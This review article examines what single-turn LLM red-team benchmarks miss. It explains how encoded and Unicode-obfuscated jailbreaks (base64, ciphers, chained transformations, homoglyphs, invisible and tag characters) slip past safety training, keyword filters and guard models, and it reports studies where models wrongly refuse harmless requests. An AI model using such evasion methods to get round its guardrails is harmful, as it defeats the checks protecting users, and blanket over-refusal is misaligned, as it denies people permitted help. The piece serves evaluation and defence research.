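# What single-turn automated red-team suites miss: multi-turn, context-dependent and encoded attacks on language models

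## How a single-turn red-team suite works and what its score covers

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails. Testers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers used to search for jailbreaks by hand, which is slow, and have since automated much of the work. The usual result is a test suite that anyone can run on a new model to get a percentage score.

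Many automated red-team suites are single-turn, meaning that each attack is one message in a fresh conversation. A judge (a person or, more often, another model) grades the one reply. The suite's score is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacks for which the judge decides that the model gave the harmful output. Real attackers can also spread a request over several messages (a multi-turn attack), rely on text already in the conversation (a context-dependent attack), or rewrite the request in a form the model can decode (an encoded attack). One such form is base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 plain characters. It is hard to say how much a single-turn suite misses, because some of the measured differences in ASR come from extra attempts or a lenient judge.

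### One test, from behaviour to verdict

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a suite from which much later work borrows parts. Conley and Chang (2026), in the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, still describe it as perhaps the most widely adopted framework of its kind. HarmBench starts from a list of 510 harmful behaviours, each a short description of something a public model should not do. Of these, 110 come with an image. The other 400 are text: 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, and 100 "contextual" behaviours, which pair a request with a passage it refers to.

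As a harmless example, suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant that must never give out the house recipe for lemon cake, and "give the lemon cake recipe" is on the list of behaviours. An attack method turns that line into a finished message, perhaps by presenting the request as dialogue in a play about a baker. The tester sends the message to the target, the model or system under test. The target writes a reply of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing the most probable next token at each step so that a second run should give the same text. A classifier then compares the reply with the behaviour and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed.

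Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, so a lemon cake recipe with an unusable oven temperature still scores 1. They wanted to measure whether the model refuses, not how capable it is. A reply that only discusses lemon cake scores 0, as does a very short or vague one. Copyright is an exception because the reply has to contain the protected text itself, which a program checks by matching fingerprints of the original. Earlier papers let their target models write replies of different lengths, which alone could change the ASR by up to 30% with the cruder judges of the time.

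The score also depends on the judge's accuracy. The HarmBench judge, a Llama 2 model with extra training for the task, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on its developers' validation set. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 300 other prompts and replies and found 78.3% agreement, with more than a quarter of the harmless cases marked as successful attacks. Part of this test was harder, since 100 of the 300 cases were benign ones chosen to resemble harmful ones. An older judge that only searched the reply for set phrases marked 64.2% of the harmless cases as successes. Two papers can therefore report different ASRs for the same model and the same messages just because they used different judges.

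### How the attacks write their messages

HarmBench does not prescribe an attack method, and its first release compared 18 of them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated attacks with human red-teamers, using HarmBench's default settings for the automated attacks. All but GPTFuzzer were among the original 18. The last column shows how Li and colleagues classify the access each attack needs.

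| Attack | How it makes its message | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | Adds a string of tokens to the end of the request and keeps swapping tokens to make an agreeing reply more probable | Weights and gradients |
| AutoPrompt | Works like GCG, with a different rule for choosing which swaps to try | Weights and gradients |
| AutoDAN | Starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote and breeds variants of them with a genetic algorithm | Outputs only |
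| GPTFuzzer | Uses a helper model to rework jailbreak templates that people wrote | Outputs only |
| PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) | Has a helper model write a message, look at the target's reply, and revise | Outputs only |
| Zero-Shot | Has a helper model write messages from the behaviour alone, without tuning them to the target | Outputs only |

PAIR produces single-turn attacks, though its repeated queries to the target can make it look multi-turn. A helper model uses the target's reply to each draft to write the next one, but each draft goes to the target as a fresh message, without the earlier exchanges. In Chao and colleagues' public archive of successful attacks, one PAIR record lists 30 queries to the target, with the first success after five, and gives one prompt and one response as the attack.

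### From verdicts to a percentage

For one behaviour *y*, one attack method *g* and one target *f*, Mazeika and colleagues define the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the messages that the method produced, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply to one of them, cut off at *T* tokens, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 or 0. In words: successes divided by attempts.

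That is a rate per attempt. Many papers instead report a rate per behaviour, where a behaviour counts as broken if any message aimed at it worked. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a suite sends five messages for each of 100 behaviours, and 50 of the 500 messages succeed. The ASR per attempt is 10%. If the successes all fall on the same ten behaviours, the rate per behaviour is also 10%, but if they fall on fifty different behaviours, it is 50%. More attempts at each behaviour can raise the rate per behaviour but cannot lower it, which matters when comparing a single message with a long conversation.

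Pooling several attack methods has a similar effect. Li and colleagues report an ensemble rate over 240 HarmBench behaviours, counting a behaviour as broken if any of their six attacks broke it. Six methods that each break 5% of the behaviours could give an ensemble rate anywhere from 5%, if they all break the same ones, to 30%, if they never overlap. The ensemble rate is an upper bound only for those six methods at those settings, although Li and colleagues call it an upper bound on automated attacks. Adding a seventh method could raise it.

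### What a low score leaves open

Suppose a suite sends 240 messages and none succeeds. If the messages were independent draws from some population of attacks, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate in that population is below about 1.25%. The result gives no bound on the success rate of other kinds of attack.

HarmBench's results show that robustness to one attack can carry over poorly to others. Every model in the comparison was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no single attack worked on all of them. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a small model to withstand GCG. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most robust models until then. The training helped less against PAIR and other methods that work differently from GCG. These models date from 2023, so the figures aren't current, but the reasoning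 doesn't depend on the models. Chao and colleagues similarly note that replaying attacks written for an undefended model against a defended one gives only a lower bound on what an attacker who knew about the defence could do.

It helps to distinguish the kinds of cases the sample leaves out because they need different remedies. The bakery example can illustrate each kind.

- **Forms of text.** The suite asks for the lemon cake recipe in plain English and never in base64, in a cipher, or with letters swapped for look-alikes from another alphabet.
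- **Exchanges.** A customer asks which flour the bakery uses, then how much butter goes with it, then how long the cake stays in the oven. No message asks for the recipe, and each question can depend on the last answer.
- **Prior context.** A price list earlier in the conversation gives the lemon cake as number seven, and the final message reads "How do I make number seven?" In a fresh conversation the same message gets nowhere.

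Of the attacks that single-turn suites miss, only multi-turn ones inherently require more than one turn. An encoded attack fits in a single message, so a single-turn suite misses it only when the attack list contains no encodings. Chao and colleagues formally define a jailbreak as any string of tokens, of any length, that elicits a reply the judge labels harmful, and a request in base64 can be such a string. A suite can include encoded requests by adding an attack method, without changing the rest of the pipeline.

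HarmBench's original list had no text attack that re-encodes the request. Its grading rules also require a reply to be in English, or otherwise easy for an English speaker to recognise as the behaviour, to count as a success. If the bakery's assistant gave away its recipe in base64, a judge that followed this rule would probably record a failed attack. A suite that adds encodings to its messages therefore has to decode the replies before grading them.

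Single-turn suites can test only part of how context affects a model. HarmBench's contextual behaviours give the target model a passage to work with, and attacks succeeded on them considerably more often than on the other text behaviours. But the passage and the request arrive in a single user message, so the context doesn't include any earlier replies from the model, as it would in an ongoing conversation.

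### What JailbreakBench and AILuminate include

The 2024 version of JailbreakBench is smaller than HarmBench and more open. It has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and each behaviour is paired with a benign one on the same topic so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. At the time, its archive of prompts held GCG and PAIR attacks, hand-written jailbreaks from a public website, and prompts found by random search. Chao and colleagues invite submissions of any attack, including encoded ones, but each test is still one prompt and one response.

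The industry counterpart is AILuminate, from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0, which tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories and grades them from Poor to Excellent. Every test is one prompt and one response, which they acknowledge leaves out hazards that emerge over a long dialogue, risks that depend on context, and the cumulative effect of repeated use. The prompts also don't use any jailbreak techniques.

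MLCommons added the techniques in a separate benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,200 of the AILuminate prompts unchanged, then again after a program had rewritten each one with a series of known jailbreak tactics. These tactics are either templates, which wrap the request in a scenario or a false claim of authority, or encodings, which transform its text through methods such as base64, translation into languages with little training data, and simple character changes. This single-turn suite therefore covers at least some encoded attacks. The paper mentions "multi-turn setups" once among the rewrites, but elsewhere it describes its prompts as single-turn, and MLCommons lists the restriction to single-turn interactions among the benchmark's limitations.

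Across 39 text models, the share of acceptable replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and no model did better under attack than without it. Two tactics caused large drops and the weakest caused almost none, but the score weights all tactics equally, so adding more weak ones would make every model look safer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on which tactics are included. They withhold the names of the tactics and models, so outsiders can't tell which encodings the score covers.

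The judge also makes errors. On a trial set, it passed 17.1% of harmful replies as acceptable and flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones as violations. If it wrongly flagged replies at that rate throughout, a model that gave no harmful replies would still lose nearly 30 points. Goel and colleagues say this accuracy falls short of what a finished version would need. They planned that version for the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 MLCommons still listed v0.5 as a draft release. A standard for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) was in development alongside it, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

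### Why testers keep using single-turn suites

Cost is the obvious reason to automate red teaming. Li and colleagues note that human red teaming is so expensive that it rarely happens at scale outside industry, whereas Chao and colleagues describe their automated pipeline as quick, cheap and usable without your own hardware. Some automated attacks still take a lot of computing time to prepare. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to generate each message with GCG, so one message for each of 240 behaviours would take about 80 hours. Once the messages exist, anyone can send them to another model and pay only for the replies.

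A fixed list of prompts also makes scores easier to compare across models. Conley and Chang sent the same 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 models, so differences in the prompts can't explain differences in the scores. An adaptive attack chooses each message after reading the last reply, so once two models answer differently, they no longer get the same test. Ghosh and colleagues defend the single-turn format on similar grounds, as a precise way to assess immediate safety concerns.

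A single reply is easier to grade than a conversation. The judge is given a description of a behaviour and a text, and decides whether the text is an instance of the behaviour. In a conversation, someone must first decide which reply to grade, or whether to grade them all together. If the prohibited behaviour is giving out a recipe, and a customer asks about flour, then butter, then the oven, someone must also decide at what point ordinary baking tips add up to the recipe.

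## Base64, ciphers and other encodings

Adding encoded requests to a single-turn suite is fairly simple, but interpreting the score is harder. A model may fail to answer because it detected a harmful request and refused, or because it couldn't decode the text. A judge that returns only 1 or 0 scores both cases as 0.

### How base64 hides a phrase

Computers store text as bytes, each a group of eight binary digits (bits). Base64 splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Six bits can hold any number from 0 to 63, and each number stands for one printable character: the capital letters for 0 to 25, the lowercase letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and the plus sign and slash for 62 and 63. The table shows the steps for "lem", the first three letters of "lemon cake".

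| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three bytes | 01101100 01100101 01101101 |
| The same bits in groups of six | 011011 000110 010101 101101 |
| Each group as a number | 27, 6, 21, 45 |
| The character for each number | b, G, V, t |

The full phrase "lemon cake" becomes `bGVtb24gY2FrZQ==`. It has ten characters including the space, so the last group holds only one letter, and two equals signs fill the gap. Base64 has no key, so anyone can reverse it with a line of code.

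Suppose the bakery puts a keyword filter in front of its assistant that blocks messages containing "lemon cake". The filter misses the encoded phrase, which contains neither word. Adding `bGVtb24gY2FrZQ==` to the list of blocked strings barely helps, because the output depends on how the letters fall into groups of three. The phrase "a lemon cake" encodes as `YSBsZW1vbiBjYWtl`, which has no two consecutive characters in common with the first string. The bakery could decode messages before filtering them, but only if its software recognises the encoding.

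A small classifier may do no better than the keyword filter. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that a model that can't decode base64 can't flag a request or reply written in it. Large models probably learned base64 from their huge training sets, and can follow instructions in it directly. The attack depends on this difference in ability between the guardrail and the model behind it.

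### Why safety training doesn't carry over

Wei and colleagues propose competing objectives as one explanation for why models answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, if an instruction gets the model to open its reply with enthusiastic agreement, a refusal becomes unlikely to follow.

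Encoded attacks work through what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. The text used for general training is far larger and more varied than the examples used for safety training, so a model can learn to read base64 or Morse code without learning to refuse requests written in them. The same reasoning applies to languages with little safety training, so *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts base64 and translation into Zulu in one category of attack. The companies don't publish their safety training data, so Wei and colleagues could check their explanation only indirectly, by observing how the models behaved.

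Wei and colleagues tried 32 harmful prompts, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, on three models from the spring of 2023. In the main base64 test, both the request and the required reply were in base64. They sorted the replies by hand into answers, refusals and unclear cases.

| Model | Answered the plain request | Answered in base64 | Refused in base64 | Unclear in base64 |
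|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3% attack success rate reflects an inability to read base64, since it also failed on a harmless control prompt in that encoding. A suite that counted only successful attacks would still rank it as by far the safest of the three models. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models can be more exposed than smaller ones, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

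GPT-4 answered 9% of the time when only the request was encoded in base64, and 6% when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues infer that encoding the request matters more, but with 32 prompts the difference is three successes against two, and for Claude it was none against one. The evidence that encoding both works best is much stronger, with 11 successes for GPT-4 and 12 for Claude. Adding instructions that exploit competing objectives raised the success rates to 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude, so a suite that tests base64 on its own can underestimate how often an attacker would succeed with it.

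In ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. Wei and colleagues expected that a later model might read ROT13 reliably, which would open another route for attacks. All three models in the paper are now obsolete, but this prediction is worth following up.

### Ciphers invented for the test

The first half of that prediction held for GPT-4o. Handa, Zhang and colleagues found in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) that the model decoded 98% of their ROT13 requests and all of their base64 requests. They suspected that developers had already added well-known encodings to safety training, so they also tried ciphers that models were less likely to have encountered.

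Word substitution, which swaps some words for others and supplies a list of the swaps, worked best on every model. A bakery customer might explain that "violin" means "lemon" and "cloud" means "cake", then ask about the violin cloud. Word reversal, which spells each word backwards, worked just as well on two of them. Handa and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They added a "priming sentence" to nudge the model towards a full answer. The first figure in each table cell is the share of requests the model decoded, and the second is the ASR.

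| Encoding | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (priming sentence only) | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Word reversal | 94% / 40% | 8% / 66% | 14% / 32% | 2% / 32% |
| Word substitution | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |

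With no cipher (the top row), Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 66% of the requests. Base64 cut that to 16% because the model couldn't read it. Reporting only the base64 figure would credit the encoding with successes that an ordinary request would have achieved more easily. The GPT-4o results are better evidence that encodings can make attacks more successful, since the model's ASR rose from 0% to 40% under word substitution.

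Gemini decoded only 8% of the reversed requests, yet the judge counted 66% as successful attacks. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often worked out part of a sentence and guessed the rest. In a separate test on harmless text, decoding accuracy dropped by an average of 22.75% when random characters replaced the English sentences, which also suggests that the models rely on guessing. But a lenient judge could produce the same gap between 8% and 66%, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

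Layering one cipher on another helped the attack only when the model could decode both. When Handa and colleagues combined word substitution with word reversal, the attack success rate rose from 40% to 78% on GPT-4o but fell from 66% to 24% on Gemini, which decoded only 2% of the doubly encoded requests.

They also tested whether the models refused harmless requests, by rewriting all 50 prompts to keep the alarming words but make the request safe. For example, a question about poisoning food became one about neutralising a poison in it. Gemini wrongly refused 16% of the safe prompts under word substitution, the highest rate in the test. It refused few under the other ciphers, probably because it could decode so little.

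Wrongful refusals can be far more common than that. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were written with look-alike letters from other alphabets, it refused 99% of both sets. A suite that sent only the harmful requests would have recorded a nearly perfect defence. Much of the effect came from the instructions that surround an encoded request and tell the model to work with it. With those instructions around plain text, the model refused 83% of the harmless requests.

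### Why no list of encodings is complete

A suite could add base64, ROT13 and word substitution and still miss most of the possibilities, because an attacker can apply one encoding to the output of another. The order matters. Reversing "lemon" and then encoding it in base64 gives `bm9tZWw=`, whereas encoding it first and then reversing the result gives `=42btVGb`. With *n* transformations to choose from at each of *k* steps, the number of possible sequences is

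$$n \times n \times \cdots \times n = n^k$$

Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, collected 20 transformations, including base64, Morse code and several kinds of reversal. These can be combined into 400 two-step sequences and 8,000 three-step sequences. A 21st transformation would raise the second number to 9,261. These counts are upper limits, since some sequences are useless (ROT13 applied twice restores the original text) and others break. For example, the words of a sentence can't be rearranged after base64 has removed the spaces. Huang still counts thousands of valid sequences of two or three steps.

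New transformations are also easy to find. When Wei and colleagues asked models to devise ways of disguising a prompt, GPT-4 suggested Spanish written in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols.

Huang required every transformation to be reversible, so that a program could encode the requests and decode the replies. The program picks a sequence of transformations at random, explains it to the target with a harmless sample sentence, and sends the encoded request. If that fails, it tries another sequence, up to 25 in all. The attack doesn't use the target's replies to choose the next sequence, although Huang calls it adaptive. Within 25 tries, the attack succeeded on 83.8% of the 320 behaviours in HarmBench's test set for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88.1% for GPT-4o and 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

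These rates depend heavily on the number of tries. Huang reports that a single random sequence had a low success rate. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{25}$$

and a *p* of only about 7% would be enough to produce the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some behaviours are harder to elicit than others, so the true average per try is probably somewhat higher. Huang also pooled the 20 transformations used singly, and they did about as well as the 25 random sequences. Chaining therefore didn't make the average attempt much stronger, but it gave the attacker a nearly endless supply of attempts. Testing all 8,000 three-step sequences on 320 behaviours would take 2.56 million messages, so any affordable suite has to take a sample.

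### What encoding costs the attacker

An encoded attack can get past safety training and still give the attacker little of use, because the target model has to decode the request and then answer it well. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) reports two experiments designed to isolate this effect. Rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced the models' ability to respond to them, and the methods that best overcame safety training tended to reduce it most. Automated judges of the time missed much of this loss and overstated how well the attacks worked.

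Souly and colleagues built a judge that grades quality as well as refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces its instructions, which are to record whether the model refused and then rate how convincing and how specific the reply was, each from 1 to 5. If a model misread half of an encoded request and gave general advice about cakes, the reply would lose marks for being unspecific. A confident recipe with the wrong oven temperature could still score well, so this judge doesn't fully measure accuracy either.

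In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured accuracy directly, using harmless multiple-choice questions about biology. They wrapped the questions in 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, and compared the scores with those for the plain questions. They tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with reasoning at the maximum setting.

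Better decoding seems to explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found a strong correlation between decoding a cipher and answering correctly (*r* = 0.79). Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This extends Wei and colleagues' point about scale to the quality of the answer. A cipher that produces nonsense from a weak model may produce a good answer from a stronger one, so testers can't assume that a harmless result will hold for the next release.

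Models still lose some accuracy on difficult tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on graduate-level science questions that need several steps of reasoning, and by 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, performance fell by an average of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they had to write out their steps in it. An attacker who needs the reply encoded as well may therefore get worse answers than one who encodes only the question.

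Anthropic tested five models, all of them Claude models, on harmless questions that they had no reason to refuse. The results show how much ability the models keep once a jailbreak works, but they don't measure how often jailbreaks work.

### How guard models score encoded text

Many developers put a second language model, called a guard model, in front of their main model as a guardrail. *BitBypass* (Nakka and Saxena, 2025) tested five guard models: OpenAI's moderation service, three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and Google's ShieldGemma. The attack replaces one sensitive word in a harmful request with its binary digits and leaves the rest in plain English. Depending on the guard and the set of prompts, 0% to 18% of the plain harmful prompts got past the guards, compared with 22% to 93% when one word was encoded.

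Nakka and Saxena describe Llama Guard 2 and 3 as robust against the attack, but both let through at least 22% of the encoded requests, the lowest rate for any guard on either set of prompts. Nakka and Saxena also tested the guards only on harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked every message containing a long run of binary digits would have scored very well, even though it would also have blocked students asking for help with their computing homework.

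For requests encoded in full, Nakka and Saxena measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. Perplexity was high for base64, Morse code and hexadecimal (another way of writing bytes), both in the guard models and in small general models. They take this as a sign that the models couldn't understand the text, but perplexity doesn't establish that, because text such as a telephone number can be hard to predict yet easy to read. A defender could even use high perplexity to spot unusual text without decoding it, at the risk of blocking programmers who paste in base64 for ordinary reasons.

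The attack works best when the attacker controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Someone building software on a model usually has that control, but a customer typing into the bakery's chat window does not. Nakka and Saxena's version for chat windows succeeded less often than the full attack.

### Grading a reply in code

A judge that can't read base64 will miss a harmful reply written in it. Decoding the reply automatically solves only part of the problem, because models make mistakes when they encode text. Getting one base64 character wrong spoils at most two letters of the decoded text, but leaving one out shifts every later group of six bits and turns the rest of the reply to gibberish. A person could notice the missing character and recover the harmful text, while a simple decoder would pass the gibberish to the judge. Wei and colleagues labelled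 all of their roughly 5,500 replies by hand for this reason.

A judge can also score a reply as a refusal when the model simply didn't understand the request. Some models respond to an encoded request by copying it back, and the judge that Zhang and colleagues used counted such replies as refusals. They tried seven ways of disguising text and discarded most of the results, because either the model couldn't read the disguised text or the copied replies distorted the refusal rate. Only two of the seven gave usable figures on more than one model. Six of the 12 faults they report in their own measurements made the models look safer than they were.

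Judges can also err in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues tried a second judge, which gave a yes or no verdict on whether a jailbreak had succeeded. It marked between 61% and 70% of the replies to harmless requests in plain English as successful jailbreaks, although those requests contained no attack. In effect it was detecting whether the model had answered at all, so they decided not to publish any ASR.

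### Where the old encodings have stopped working

Plain base64 fails against many small models because they can't read it. Handa and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of their base64 requests, and Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, could read base64. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode base64, and that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13. A low attack success rate for these encodings on a small model is therefore not evidence of good safety training.

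Somewhat larger open models can read base64 and sometimes answer harmful prompts written in it. The same paper tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 150 harmful prompts in base64. About 21% and 18% of their replies, respectively, scored above 0.3 for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale. The paper calls this limited effectiveness, which is fair given how low that threshold is.

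GPT-4o is the clearest case of a model that could read base64 but usually didn't comply. It decoded every request, yet the ASR was 10%. GPT-4's rate had been 34% a year earlier, but the two studies used different prompts and judges, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Word substitution still reached 40% on GPT-4o, so training a model to refuse requests in one encoding evidently doesn't teach it to refuse them in others.

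The evidence on the Claude models of late 2025 and early 2026 is about their guardrails. Zhu and colleagues report that most of their 28 jailbreaks, a set that includes plain base64, do not defeat Anthropic's current production classifiers. They checked this with 25 harmful biology prompts, so the result may not hold for subjects the classifiers don't cover. Some elaborate ciphers got past the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

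None of these studies reports how often a 2026 frontier model refuses a base64 request when no guardrail is in place. AILuminate Security can't supply that figure because it doesn't name its tactics or models.

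## Unicode look-alikes and invisible characters

Some changes to a text barely show on screen, unlike an encoded string such as `bGVtb24gY2FrZQ==`. An attacker can add invisible characters or swap a letter for a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different number in Unicode (the standard catalogue of the world's characters). *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) classes homoglyphs with encodings, as another case of mismatched generalisation. But these tricks work mainly against guardrails, so a suite that includes them can still miss the problem if it sends its messages straight to the model.

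### From code points to tokens

Unicode gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter o is U+006F, and the Cyrillic о, which most fonts draw the same way, is U+043E. Some code points are invisible by design because they only control how the surrounding text behaves. Computers usually store code points as UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each.

A program called a tokeniser cuts the stored text into tokens and gives the language model a number for each, so the model never receives the shapes of the letters. A common word like "lemon" usually becomes one or two familiar tokens. Replacing the Latin o with a Cyrillic о forces the tokeniser to use shorter, rarer tokens instead.

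In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that these characters could seriously disrupt the language software of the time. When they replaced one "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike, Google Translate returned the Russian word for "father". They also made up to five changes to each of 250 abusive sentences, using a search to find the most effective changes, and ran the altered sentences through an IBM toxicity filter. Homoglyphs, characters that reverse the reading order and hidden backspaces cut the filter's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the filter's tokeniser removed them.

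Spammers had found some of these tricks earlier. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), attackers were putting zero-width characters into malicious links in 2018 to get them past Microsoft Office 365's security checks.

### One word, seven spellings

Suppose the bakery's filter blocks any message containing "lemon". None of the spellings below matches the blocked word. The third column shows the effect of NFKC, a standard Unicode clean-up that replaces variants of a character with the plain version.

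| Spelling | What a person sees | After NFKC | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic о (U+043E) in place of o | lemon | Unchanged | A table of look-alikes |
| Full-width letters (U+FF4C and so on) | Wide, spaced letters | lemon | NFKC |
| Mathematical bold letters (U+1D425 and so on) | Bold letters | lemon | NFKC |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) after the m | lemon | Unchanged | Removal of the character |
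| Variation selector (U+FE00) after the m | lemon | Unchanged | Removal of the character |
| Tag characters (U+E006C and so on) | Nothing | Unchanged | Conversion to letters, or removal |
| "nomel" after a right-to-left override (U+202E) | lemon | Unchanged | The order shown on screen |

Large models can often, but not always, read a word that contains a homoglyph. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alikes but miss others, including one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. Small classifiers have more trouble. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a small language model, caught every unaltered sample. It caught 59% when 20% of the characters were swapped for homoglyphs, and swapping more made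 almost no further difference.

Unicode has full-width letters for East Asian typesetting and mathematical letters for formulas. A person notices that they look unusual but reads them easily, while the tokeniser receives different code points from those of the plain alphabet.

A zero-width space is an invisible character that marks where a line may break. Placed inside "lemon", it splits the word for the tokeniser, so the model may receive "lem", some tokens for the space, and "on". Whether such characters stay invisible depends on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace, though some may show up in other programs.

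Unicode tag characters can hide a whole message. They mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation, but almost no font displays them, so a person sees nothing. A filter that ignores them misses the message too. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as text and follow instructions written in them.

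Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, which choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a plain tick and a coloured emoji tick. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but most tokenisers still turn each one into three or four tokens. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this for six tokenisers.

Unicode includes direction control characters because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. These characters can make text appear on screen in a different order from the one in which it is stored. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, a person reading a payment instruction sees account 1234, but a translation system outputs account 4321.

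### What normalisation repairs and what it damages

NFKC converts full-width and mathematical letters to plain ones because Unicode lists them as variants of the plain letters. It does not change the Cyrillic о because that is a separate letter, even though it looks the same as the Latin o.

Even NFKC can change what a text means. The Unicode Consortium warns in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For example, it would turn "1¼ cups" into "11⁄4 cups" and 10² into 102. The Consortium recommends NFC for general text, but NFC only unifies different ways of storing the same character, so it doesn't repair any of the seven spellings. A guardrail can avoid the damage by checking an NFKC copy while the model receives the original.

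Handling the Cyrillic о requires a confusables table, which lists characters that people could mistake for one another. Unicode's table covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Software uses the table to turn a text into a "skeleton". According to the Docs.rs documentation for *intl 0.3.0*, the software drops invisible characters, separates letters from their accents, replaces each character with its standard look-alike, and separates the accents again. Two texts look alike if their skeletons match.

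A skeleton is useful only for comparison with other skeletons. Unicode's table replaces m with "rn" because the two look similar in many fonts, so the skeleton of "lemon" is "lernon". A filter that converts messages but not its list of blocked words would miss a blocked word like "lemon" even when it is spelled normally.

Using the table to clean up text would also corrupt text in other languages. The Russian word for cake, "торт", would mix Cyrillic and Latin letters because the table replaces its о and р with Latin ones. Nearly all of the table's replacements are Latin, as paultendo points out in *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, so it does little to protect readers of other scripts.

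Another common check flags text that mixes alphabets. It would catch "lemon" with a Cyrillic о, but not a zero-width space, which belongs to no alphabet. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in 40 languages, found that inserted invisible characters survived NFC, NFKC, two settings of a mixed-alphabet check and a skeleton conversion. Its skeleton conversion didn't remove invisible characters, so testers can't assume that a library will remove them.

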